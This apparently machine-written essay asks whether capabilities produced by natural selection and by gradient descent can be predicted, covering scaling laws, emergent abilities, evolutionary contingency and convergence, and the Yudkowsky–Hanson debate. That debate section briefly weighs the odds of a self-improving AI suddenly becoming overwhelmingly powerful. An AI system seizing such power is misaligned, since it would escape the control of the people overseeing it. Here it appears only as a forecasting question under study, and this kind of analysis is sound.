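# Predicting new capabilities from simple optimising processes

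## What it means to predict a capability from its starting conditions

Natural selection and gradient descent are optimising processes, which repeatedly vary something and keep what scores better. Natural selection works on populations of living things and has produced wings, eyes and the human capacity for language. Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. Each rule can be written in a few lines that contain nothing about flight or arithmetic. Yet birds fly, and language models add numbers although nobody wrote an addition routine into them.

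A capability here is something a system can reliably do when tested. The starting conditions are whatever is in place before the process runs: the rule, the material or architecture it works on, the environment or data, and the resources. Predicting a capability means using those conditions to say something about it before anyone has run the process. This involves at least four separate tasks, and a forecaster can do well at one and badly at another.

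### How the two processes work

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin's formula, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Macroevolution* (2019), natural selection needs variation, fitness and heritability. Individuals differ, some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. In each round, errors in copying DNA produce new variants, regardless of what would be useful. The bearers of some variants survive and reproduce more than others, so the next round starts with more of those variants. The starting conditions are the ancestral population (its genomes and its size), the mutation rate and the environment.

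Populations also change through genetic drift, not just selection. Drift is the luck of which variants get passed on, and it can make a harmful variant more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolution* points out that mathematical models of evolution are typically statistical for this sort of reason, so they describe what tends to happen.

Gradient descent works on a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. For a language model, one round of training goes like this:

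1. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. The training program computes the loss, which is the model's average error. For a language model the error is large when the token that really came next had a low probability.
3. The program works out the gradient, which is a list giving, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly.
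4. Every parameter moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next round begins with new text.

Each parameter x changes at the rate −α ∂U/∂x, where U is the loss and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. The starting conditions are the architecture, the training text, the learning rate and similar settings, the compute, and the random seed. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). The seed is a number that fixes the parameters' random initial values and the shuffled order of the text. Two runs that differ only in their seeds are repeats of one experiment. According to an explainer by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, programmers specify how the network learns from data but leave open how it will deliver the result.

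For small changes, evolution by random mutation can behave much like gradient descent, even though it never computes a gradient. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simple evolutionary procedure on a single network. Each step adds a small random number, drawn from a bell curve of width σ, to every parameter and measures the loss again. If the loss has not risen, the procedure keeps the mutated network. If the loss has risen by ΔU, it keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection, and otherwise returns to the old network. A mutation that points downhill is more likely to survive than its mirror image, so the average surviving step also points downhill. The paper proves that, in the limit of small σ, the average over many runs follows gradient descent with a learning rate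 of βσ²/2, and a single run follows it with added random noise. The proof covers only this procedure, and schemes with populations of networks that communicate, or with mutations that rewire the network, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

Populations can come into the same algebra by another route. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation, an accounting identity for how the average of a trait θ changes when w is relative fitness:

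Δ(mean θ) = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

The covariance term is large when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term covers changes in the trait itself from one generation to the next. Frank rewrites the equation as Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where f is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or parameter, M is a matrix that rescales the slope, b is systematic pushes such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M is the covariance of traits across the population, so a trait that does not vary cannot respond to selection, however useful a change would be. As the population narrows to a point, the equation for an average becomes an equation for a single set of parameters, as when training one model. Training lowers loss rather than raising fitness, but this is only a difference of sign.

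Frank's law does not forecast capabilities. Frank calls it a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and it covers only one step at a time. Predicting a capability would require the slopes at points the process has not reached yet, and in practice finding those usually means running the process. Evolution and training also differ in a way the algebra does not remove. Organisms change their surroundings as they evolve, as *Reflections on the Predictability of Evolution* (Mas, Lagadeuc and Vandenkoornhuyse, 2020) stresses, so what counts as fit keeps shifting, whereas the loss on a fixed body of text is the same function throughout training.

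### Four forecasts about addition

Multi-digit addition is a convenient example because anyone can check the answers. For a language model it is a downstream task, which means that people test the trained model on it although the score was not the training objective. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them, so that different models' results can be compared.

Consider a forecaster in early 2020, before OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The easiest forecast is that some new capability will appear. Scaling laws, fitted formulas for how loss falls as models, data and compute grow, already said that a larger model would predict text better. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, observe that lower loss goes along, on average, with better scores on many downstream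 tasks. So the forecaster could say with some confidence that GPT-3 would do something its predecessors could not, and would have been right. (In biology even this forecast can fail over a given period, since many fossil species barely change for very long stretches.)

Predicting which capability will appear is harder than predicting that some new one will. Training text from the internet contains sums, so it would have been reasonable to guess that a model would learn to add, but many other guesses would have been reasonable too, whether or not they came true. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) separates predicting the abilities that a model of a given size and training set will develop from predicting all the abilities that such models could ever develop, and suggests that the full set may have no bound. Predicting whether a model will develop one named ability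 is much easier than listing every ability it will develop. Even after training, some abilities can remain undiscovered. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), people appear to have discovered only after GPT-3 was trained that it could learn practical tasks from a few examples in its input. They did not discover that it could reason in written steps until months after its broad release.

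Mas and colleagues give a biological example. Take a microbe that can feed on ten nutrients and keep it where only one of them is available. They expect it to specialise on that nutrient, and over evolutionary time the genes for using the other nine may decay. An innovation that lets the microbe take up an eleventh nutrient seems difficult to predict. The loss of an unused function is therefore easier to predict than the gain of a new one, because it follows more directly from the environment.

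Even a forecaster who had named addition in advance would have struggled to predict the model size at which it would appear. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 family models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit sums right, while the 13-billion model got 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. The smaller models' scores were nearly flat, so extending their trend would not have predicted the jump. They compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are more predictable than single days. Similarly, one task is a tiny part of everything a model does, and performance on it can change fast while the average changes smoothly.

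The question "When will a model be able to add?" also has no single answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition, 25–26% on four-digit operations and 9–10% on five-digit operations. A forecast of timing must specify the number of digits and the required accuracy before anyone can judge whether it was right.

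A forecaster who knows how often models of a given size learn a capability can still be wrong about a particular run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the architecture that language models use) only on addition. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a model passed only if what it had learned carried over to longer numbers. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in the random seed. At many sizes, the models either handled the longer sums well or mostly failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose mostly gradually with model size, though it jumped between two layers and three.

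A lucky seed doesn't carry over to a larger model either. Zhao and colleagues note that the starting values a seed produces at one model size aren't meaningfully related to those it produces at another, so a successful small run is no better evidence about the large run with the same seed than about a large run with any other seed. The loss may not help much either. In a separate test, they took 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, re-randomised the last layer of each, and trained them further. The losses formed one smooth hump, while the scores on a multiple-choice benchmark split into clusters. These models are small. Nobody trains hundreds of full-size models from scratch to see how much their results vary, because it would be too expensive.

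### Two senses of contingency

In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty distinguished two things biologists can mean when they call an outcome contingent. The essay is about the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had asked whether life would turn out the same if its history ran again from an earlier point.

An outcome can depend on chance, so that the same starting point in the same environment leads to different results. Beatty illustrates this with two simulated populations of 100 individuals in which a gene starts at the same frequency and, without selection, drifts to different frequencies. An outcome can also depend on earlier history, so that different starting points lead to different results even where selection pushes the same way. Whales and fish both lack legs, for example, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have small remnants of a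 pelvis. By contrast, a marble at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its final position doesn't show where it started.

The distinction affects how much a forecaster can gain from knowing more about the starting point. If the outcome depends only on history, better knowledge of the starting point could in principle make the forecast exact, but if the outcome is sensitive to chance, even a complete description of everything except the chance events gives only probabilities.

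*Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (Xie, Pu and colleagues, 2021) explains which experiments can separate the two senses. It calls the first "chance", meaning that more than one outcome has a probability above zero from a given start, and keeps "contingency" for the second, meaning that those probabilities change with the start or with later conditions. Many repeats from one starting point can reveal chance but not contingency. One run from each of several starting points can show that outcomes differ, but not whether chance or contingency is responsible. Separating them takes many repeats from many starting points. A single run from a single start reveals neither, which is a problem for studying the origin of complex cells and other major transitions (rare changes in how life is organised), because history may offer only one case.

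Research on language models has a similar difficulty because, as Zhao and colleagues note, scaling studies usually plot one training run at each size. A jump between two neighbouring points could come from the extra size or from a lucky seed, and the plot alone cannot show which. Enough repeated runs can reveal that an outcome depends on both the training data and the seed. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, small models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. Including more sentences with nested clauses elsewhere in the training data made models more likely to learn the correct rule. But even when the relevant part of the data consisted entirely of such sentences, some seeds still produced models that followed the cruder rule.

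### Three senses of "emergent"

The word "emergent" causes more trouble than "contingent", since people use it for three separate things and often mean two of them at once.

The oldest use of "emergent" concerns parts and wholes. *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to computer science, calls a property emergent when the whole system has it and the individual components do not. GPT-3's addition qualifies at two digits as much as at five, because no single parameter can add. As CSET remarks, everything a neural network learns to do qualifies, so this sense of the word does little to distinguish the surprising cases. By contrast, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a pocket calculator as capable but not emergent, because engineers built in its arithmetic functions.

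"Emergent" can also mean sudden, when performance rises from near failure to clear success over a small increase in time, size or compute. It can also mean unforeseen, which depends on the forecaster as much as on the system. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) includes unpredictability in its definition. It notes that anyone can calculate exactly what one artificial neuron will do with a given input, but that the behaviour of the whole model is hard to predict from such calculations. *Emergence* does not include unpredictability in its definition.

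The usual reference for emergence in language models is a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025) and could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. CSET points out that the first part of this definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the 2022 paper's claims rest on both.

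A sudden change can be predictable, as when water freezes abruptly at a known temperature. A gradual change can also be surprising. Ganguli and colleagues were surprised to find that language models became increasingly usable as simple recommendation systems as they grew, with very little training data for the purpose. Three-digit addition in GPT-3 was emergent in all three senses, which is perhaps why it became a stock example and why it is a poor guide to which sense a writer means.

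There are three main views on how well new capabilities can be predicted. The first is that nobody can predict them from the starting conditions. The second is that capabilities follow regular trends, which a forecaster can measure early and extrapolate. The third is that a forecaster can know the odds that a capability will appear, but not whether it will appear in a particular run.

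## The view that new capabilities cannot be foreseen

People who hold this view claim that when an optimising process produces something of a new kind, what came before gives no useful warning. Few of them claim that nobody can know anything about the future. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for the view in two blog posts in November 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly a self-improving AI might become powerful. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the replies.

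### Nine billion years without a replicator

The first post, "The First World Takeover", starts with the Big Bang. For the next nine billion years, Yudkowsky wrote, how common a thing was depended on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. Some stars burned longer than others, but they did not pass on what made them last, so later stars did not last longer as a result. He used bits to measure how much structure could arise by accident. A pattern with forty bits of structure turns up by chance about once in 2⁴⁰ tries, or once in a trillion. One with a thousand bits would probably not exist anywhere in the universe.

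Then a molecule, or a cycle of chemicals, formed that could copy itself. In Yudkowsky's example, which uses made-up numbers, if the first replicator had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming and then made 10¹⁰ copies of itself, an observer looking in random places would have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of finding the pattern. But he thought the copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies, because some of the faulty copies were better at replicating, which started natural selection.

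The first replicator was unlike anything that had come before it. "No extrapolation of previous trends could have spotted it," Yudkowsky wrote, and he doubted that he would have guessed it himself. Someone who saw it form might well have expected it to spread to the walls of its tidal pool and stop there, and the idea that it would eventually lead to squirrels would have seemed insane.

The second post, "Surprised by Brains", is a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution at work but have never seen an intelligence. They argue about early humans, who have just begun to talk. The Believer thinks that brains with language will design complicated machines perhaps a thousand times faster than evolution can. The Sceptic objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that a hand axe is unimpressive compared with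 a dividing cell. The Sceptic also asks how brains could make anything without ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins), and argues that chimpanzees should be about 95% as good at trading ideas as these hominids because they share 95% of their genome. The Believer has several guesses about why the chimpanzees might fall behind, but can't choose among them.

Both characters greatly underestimate how fast brains will design things. The Believer's boldest forecast is that in a billion years' time, brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years. Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier post that human programmers can design a complex machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Someone who thought about how brains work, and looked beyond what they had done so far, could still have guessed that they would design things.

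Yudkowsky wrote the story knowing how it ended. The Sceptic's reasons are sensible and would have led to the right answer about nearly every other novelty that evolution produced. To judge how much weight such reasons deserve, a forecaster would need to know how many promising novelties came to nothing, and neither post includes that number.

### Extrapolating a trend and modelling a cause

Hanson accepted the history, except that he thought life had probably begun before the Earth formed, which would make the empty period shorter. He disagreed about what a forecaster can do when an event has no close precedent. In his reply, "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he pointed out that people always reason about things by ignoring some details and keeping others. They consider a hammer's volume and mass when judging how much it adds to the load in a tool kit, but its length and electrical conductivity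 when judging whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. A new thing can differ from everything before it and still share the features that matter for a given question. For machine intelligence, Hanson took those features from research on economic growth and compared its arrival with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which had suddenly sped up growth.

Yudkowsky thought that putting these events in one group already assumed most of the conclusion. But in the same exchange he narrowed his own claim by conceding that, although nobody could have predicted the dawn of life from its similarity to an earlier event, someone could have modelled the atoms, which went on behaving as they always had. In his example, we can predict that Socrates will die from hemlock because other people who drank it died. We can also predict it by knowing that a chemical in hemlock disrupts the junctions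 between nerves and muscles, and this would work even if nobody had ever drunk it.

A later post in the debate describes a case where this second kind of prediction succeeded. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago was building a pile of uranium and graphite, layer by layer. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms, and the average number of new splits per split is k. While k is below 1, the radiation rises and then levels off, but above 1 it keeps growing. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. Someone who had only the readings from the morning of the test would have seen only rises that levelled off. That afternoon, as his team pulled a control rod out another twelve inches, Fermi announced that this time the reading would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes with k at only 1.0006.

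Fermi knew which number to watch, and he could take measurements while it was still safely below 1. Someone watching a tidal pool before the first replicator appeared would have had neither advantage. The concession therefore barely weakens Yudkowsky's argument in that case, since modelling a planet's chemistry atom by atom was never practical. But it does mean that his argument is against extrapolating trends and leaves open how much someone who understood the process could predict.

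Another objection, from a commenter on the first post, was that no observer before the first replicator had a model in which such a break was possible, whereas by 2008 people had models that gave the next break some probability. Hanson expected it to come through computer emulations of human brains. In the dialogue, the Believer cites the first replicator as proof that such breaks happen, while the Sceptic uses it to show how slow optimisation is. Past breaks are a reason to expect more of them, but they are a poor guide to how large the next one will be.

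Hanson put the chance that the historical series he relied on would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half, so a departure from it would surprise him by only one or two bits. He gave a probability below 1% that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%. These estimates differ widely, but two observers before the first replicator would have had no basis for estimating odds at all.

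### Gould's rerun of life

Stephen Jay Gould's argument is about evolution once it is under way. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he based it on the Burgess Shale, a deposit in the Canadian Rockies that preserves soft-bodied animals from roughly 500 million years ago. Gould believed that these animals had a wider range of basic body plans than today's sea animals, and that most of those plans had since died out. He saw no sign that the survivors had been better built, so he thought an expert at the time could not have predicted which animals would survive. One of the less conspicuous animals, *Pikaia*, seemed to him to be an early relative of the vertebrates. If its line had ended, there might have been no fish, birds or humans. He concluded that if evolution started again from that point, it would produce different forms of life.

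Lobkovsky and Koonin (2012), in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, describe Gould's view in more mathematical terms. Small initial differences between two histories grow exponentially, and natural selection can follow many branching paths. If so, even a very accurate description of the ancient seas would not have let a forecaster predict far ahead.

The Burgess fossils are weak evidence for Gould's view, because they record only one run of evolution. Palaeontologists have also placed many of the strangest Burgess animals on early side branches of living groups, which leaves fewer lost body plans than Gould counted. Whether a rerun would turn out the same also depends on how finely someone describes the outcome. A world without vertebrates could still have fast swimmers with good eyes, such as squid. Lobkovsky and Koonin mention that cows and langur monkeys, which both ferment plant matter in the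 front part of the gut, separately acquired seven identical mutations in the gene for the enzyme lysozyme. In laboratory reruns with microbes, separate populations tend to have changes in the same genes more often than they have exactly the same mutations.

### Processes with no shortcut

Even if a forecaster knew the starting conditions exactly and chance played no part, predicting the outcome of a process might take as much work as running it. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such a process computationally irreducible. The orbit of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position at any date without calculating its earlier positions. An irreducible process has no such formula, so finding its state after a million steps takes about a million steps of computation. Wolfram distinguishes this from chaos, where prediction is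 difficult because a complete prediction requires complete knowledge of the initial conditions.

His examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Under rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if all three cells are 0, if all three are 1, or if only the left neighbour is 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. With a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. A general shortcut for rule 110 would therefore be a shortcut for every possible computation, including the one the shortcut itself performs, and no computer has such a shortcut.

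The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to define weak emergence. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts, their rules and the starting conditions, but nobody can derive it except by simulating the process. This gives the "unforeseen" sense of emergence a firmer basis, because it no longer depends on how clever or well informed a particular forecaster is. If addition in a language model were weakly emergent, we could find out whether a certain model would learn it only by training the model or doing a computation of about the same size.

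A proof about rule 110 does not show whether natural selection and gradient descent are irreducible. Such proofs are rare even for cellular automata. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they knew of a proof for only rule 110 among the 256 rules. For other rules that look just as complicated, irreducibility was a conjecture based on watching them run.

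### Coarse forecasts of irreducible processes

Even where irreducibility holds, it only rules out shortcuts to the exact outcome. Engineers can predict the air pressure in an office, even though the room contains about 10²⁵ air molecules and, according to *Prediction* (2010), the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether cellular automata also allow coarse predictions. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single symbol, which threw away some of the detail. Then they looked for a new rule, acting on the symbols, that would keep pace with the old one. Running the old rule for N steps and then grouping the cells had to give the same result as grouping them first and running the new rule for one step. If f is the old rule, g the new rule and C the grouping, the condition is

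C(fᴺ(a)) = g(C(a)) for every possible row a.

The cellular automaton rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. A solid stretch of 1s loses one block from each end at every step, so its length determines when it will vanish. The finer details are as hard to predict as before.

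They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, and may have failed on the other 16 only because they lacked computing power. This doesn't make all 240 predictable, because the coarse version is sometimes as complicated as the original. For rule 110, the only predictable version they found among the 256 rules carries almost no information. Rule 110 never produces the string 01010, so if a description records only whether a block contains that string, the answer after the first step is always no. This forecast about an irreducible process is correct but has little use.

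Israeli and Goldenfeld had to try different block sizes and groupings until one met the condition, because their method does not show in advance which will work. A forecaster of capabilities has a similar problem. A test score is a coarse feature of a model because it reduces billions of parameters to one number. It could therefore be predictable even if the details of training are irreducible, but this is not guaranteed. Researchers measured loss in many models to discover that it follows a simple law, and they have to find out separately whether a score on addition does too.

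### Surprising abilities in language models

In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues centred their account of language models on the contrast between loss and specific abilities. The scaling laws for loss are power laws, which form straight lines on a log-log plot, and they had held over several orders of magnitude, so developers could calculate beforehand what a given improvement in loss would cost. After addition, the paper's next example of an abrupt gain is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as law and history, where guessing gives 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%, but the gap in size is so wide that a fairly gradual rise would also fit. Some Google models that write computer programs are a better example of an abrupt gain. The share of their programs that solved a given problem rose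 from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

Ganguli and colleagues also gave an example of abilities that stayed hidden after training. The video game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 with extra training for fantasy role-playing, but players found that with the right inputs it would discuss any topic. The researchers thought that language models were developing rapidly because they were predictable in some ways, but that their unpredictability in others made it hard to anticipate the consequences of releasing them.

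Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of abilities that met its definition of emergent, along with the size at which each had first appeared. Three-digit addition and subtraction first appeared in the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, trained with 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. That model still got most three-digit additions wrong, so the threshold marks the first sign of the ability rather than reliable performance.

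Their other instructive case is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can recognise which meaning of a word a sentence intends. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which also reads in only one direction, did better than guessing once it reached 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3's developers had offered a causal explanation for its failure, but the change they proposed turned out to be unnecessary. This is perhaps better evidence for the pessimistic view than the addition scores are, because it counts against modelling causes as well as against extrapolating trends.

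The view covers only some abilities, however. According to Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a summary by two members of the same team, performance on many tasks grows predictably with scale, but on others it surges at some threshold. The threshold also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat guessing while larger models from two other families, trained with more compute, did not. They suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. One team found that training on written instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a threshold found in one family of models will hold in another.

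Like Yudkowsky, Wei and colleagues argued against extrapolation, in their case from the scores of smaller models. They suggested some reasons why a task might require a model of a minimum size. A task that takes many steps in sequence may need a network with at least a corresponding number of layers, and answering factual questions without looking anything up may need enough parameters to store the facts. A forecaster could use such limits to rule out models that are too small, but not to predict which of the larger ones will succeed. Wei and colleagues also acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump, a criticism that others later made much more strongly. For six tasks, they measured the models' error in predicting the correct answer and found that it was already falling in small models whose test scores were still close to chance. They could not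 tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

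## The view that capabilities follow regular trends

People who think capabilities follow regular trends expect most abilities to resemble Wei and colleagues' six tasks, where the error fell before the scores rose. They think a forecaster who tracks the right quantity will see a smooth curve, and that most surprises come from tracking the wrong quantity. Their main evidence in biology is that separate lineages repeatedly evolve similar solutions, and in machine learning it is a formula that relates loss to compute.

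### Convergence on a few solutions

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the Burgess Shale animals himself, drew the opposite conclusion to Gould's. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he argued that evolution has "surprisingly few choices". As Tobler, Greenway and Kelley summarise his reasoning in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence* (2026), life on Earth offers a finite set of niches, and only a limited number of designs solve the problems each niche poses. Conway Morris compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean. If he is right, most of evolution resembles Beatty's marble, which ends up at the bottom of the bowl wherever it starts. A forecaster could then ignore much of a lineage's history and ask which designs work.

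His evidence is a long list of convergences, some of them between very distant organisms. *Haplozoon* is a single-celled parasite that lives in the guts of marine worms. It has evolved the body plan of a tapeworm, with structures for attaching itself, segments that break away and a hairy surface, although tapeworms are animals and *Haplozoon* is not. Some bacteria build compartments called carboxysomes, whose many-sided protein shells closely resemble the coats of viruses but evolved independently. Conway Morris also counted at least two and perhaps four separate origins of flight among the theropods, the two-legged dinosaurs from which birds descend. (One of the flyers, the four-winged *Microraptor*, probably glided.)

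The theropods are the least convincing of these cases because they were related to one another. They already walked on two legs, many had feathers or similar coverings, and the ancestors of the flying species had become small before any of them flew. Conway Morris called the first two traits vital pre-adaptations and asked how probable a theropod-like animal was. He answered that another group of reptiles had produced similar bodies in the Triassic, including one that palaeontologists had mistaken for a dinosaur. But those animals were also reptiles and shared much of their anatomy with theropods, which leaves open how probable that shared anatomy was.

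Biologists disagree about the cause of such resemblances. *Body-axis organization in tetrapods* (2022) describes two positions. One is that development produces many variants, and selection removes all but the few good ones. The other is that development can produce only a few variants, and related lineages resemble each other because they share these limits. The forecast should hold for any lineage that faces the same problem if selection is responsible, but only for lineages that develop in a similar way if development is.

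Tobler and colleagues tested the influence of ancestry and environment on ten populations of livebearing fish, which span 40 million years of divergence. Each population had independently colonised springs full of hydrogen sulfide, which poisons most animals at tiny concentrations. For each of the 45 pairs of populations, they counted how many of 11,390 genes active in the gills showed a shared shift in activity compared with fish from ordinary water. They expected more shared shifts in closely related pairs and in pairs from similar springs. Similarity between the springs had a large effect, but relatedness had no detectable effect. This supports Conway Morris's view, since the environment predicted the result better than ancestry did. It also suggests that some of what looks like chance comes from describing environments too crudely, since "sulfide spring" covers places that differ in temperature,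 acidity and climate. However, all ten populations belong to one family of fish, and the study measured changes in gene activity, which fall far short of new capabilities.

A more general problem is that lists of convergences contain only successes. Forecasting from them would also require counting the lineages that faced the same problem and never evolved the solution. Tobler and colleagues remark that convergence is relatively easy to document, whereas a failure to converge could be due to chance or to some cause that nobody has identified.

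In a well-known laboratory experiment with 12 initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, one gained the ability to use citrate as food after more than 30,000 generations. Conway Morris accepted that the mutations were a matter of luck. But most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* can acquire the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass around, so he called the contingency "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". His reply is fair if the forecast is that some microbe will use citrate, but it doesn't help predict whether a particular population will do so, or when.

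### The scaling law for loss

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic scaling law as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute, though the same form works with the number of parameters or the amount of data. L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute developers used. For language models, *Fast and Simplex* (2025) identifies the floor with the entropy of natural text, which measures how uncertain the next token is even for a perfect predictor. For example, several words could follow "She put the cup on the". A is the gap between the loss and the floor when C equals 1. The exponent α determines how fast the gap closes, since every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by 10^(−α).

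Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three training runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. Under the formula, each tenfold increase must then shrink the gap between the loss and its floor to 0.8 of its previous size, so α is about 0.097. The first drop of 0.40 was a fifth of the original gap, so that gap was 2.00 and the floor is 1.50. A run with 10,000 units, a hundred times more than the largest so far, is four tenfold increases above the first, so its predicted loss is 1.50 + 2.00 × 0.8⁴, or about 2.32.

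The prediction depends on whether the formula includes a floor. A power law with no floor that passes through the first and third points gives 3.12 for the middle one instead of 3.10, a difference that a little measurement noise would hide. But it predicts 2.21 instead of 2.32 at 10,000 units, and at 100 million units it predicts 1.39, which is below the floor. This problem affects real data too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six models from the Pythia family with and without a floor, and the two exponents differed by a factor of nearly two.

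One of the best-known early studies, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), included no floor on the loss in its law for compute and found an exponent of about 0.054. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 12%. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that two of their formulas would contradict each other far beyond the sizes they had studied, so they expected the trend to break down before that point. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise treats the law as an empirical model that applies locally, because the slope can differ between ranges.

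Even so, the trends are impressively regular. *Fast and Simplex* cites recent studies in which most new modelling and training techniques shifted the curve but left its exponent much the same. A forecaster can therefore predict something about how the loss will fall without knowing what methods developers will invent. To forecast how well a model will add, though, they also need to know how the loss relates to a test score.

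### Sudden gains that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed such a link in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* and used it to explain why smooth progress could look sudden. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a smooth fall in loss means a smooth rise in p. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and scores a point only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the answer scores a point with probability p¹⁰.

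| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors, but the exact-match score (the share of answers that are entirely correct) rises only from 0.1% to 11%. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error per answer and adds about 55 percentage points. Small test sets make the early progress even harder to see. About nine times in ten, a model with p = 0.5 would score zero on a 100-question test, and researchers would probably record that it couldn't do the task at all.

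Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, the models showed sudden gains when the answer had four or five digits. The gains became gradual when the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. However, the curves had only four points, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, where the largest gains occurred.

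Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by different researchers. If sudden gains came from the models, they should appear under most reasonable metrics, but the team found possible cases under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under one of two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the model rates the correct option highest and none otherwise. Roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families also make nearly 90,000 combinations, some of which would probably show a jump by chance.

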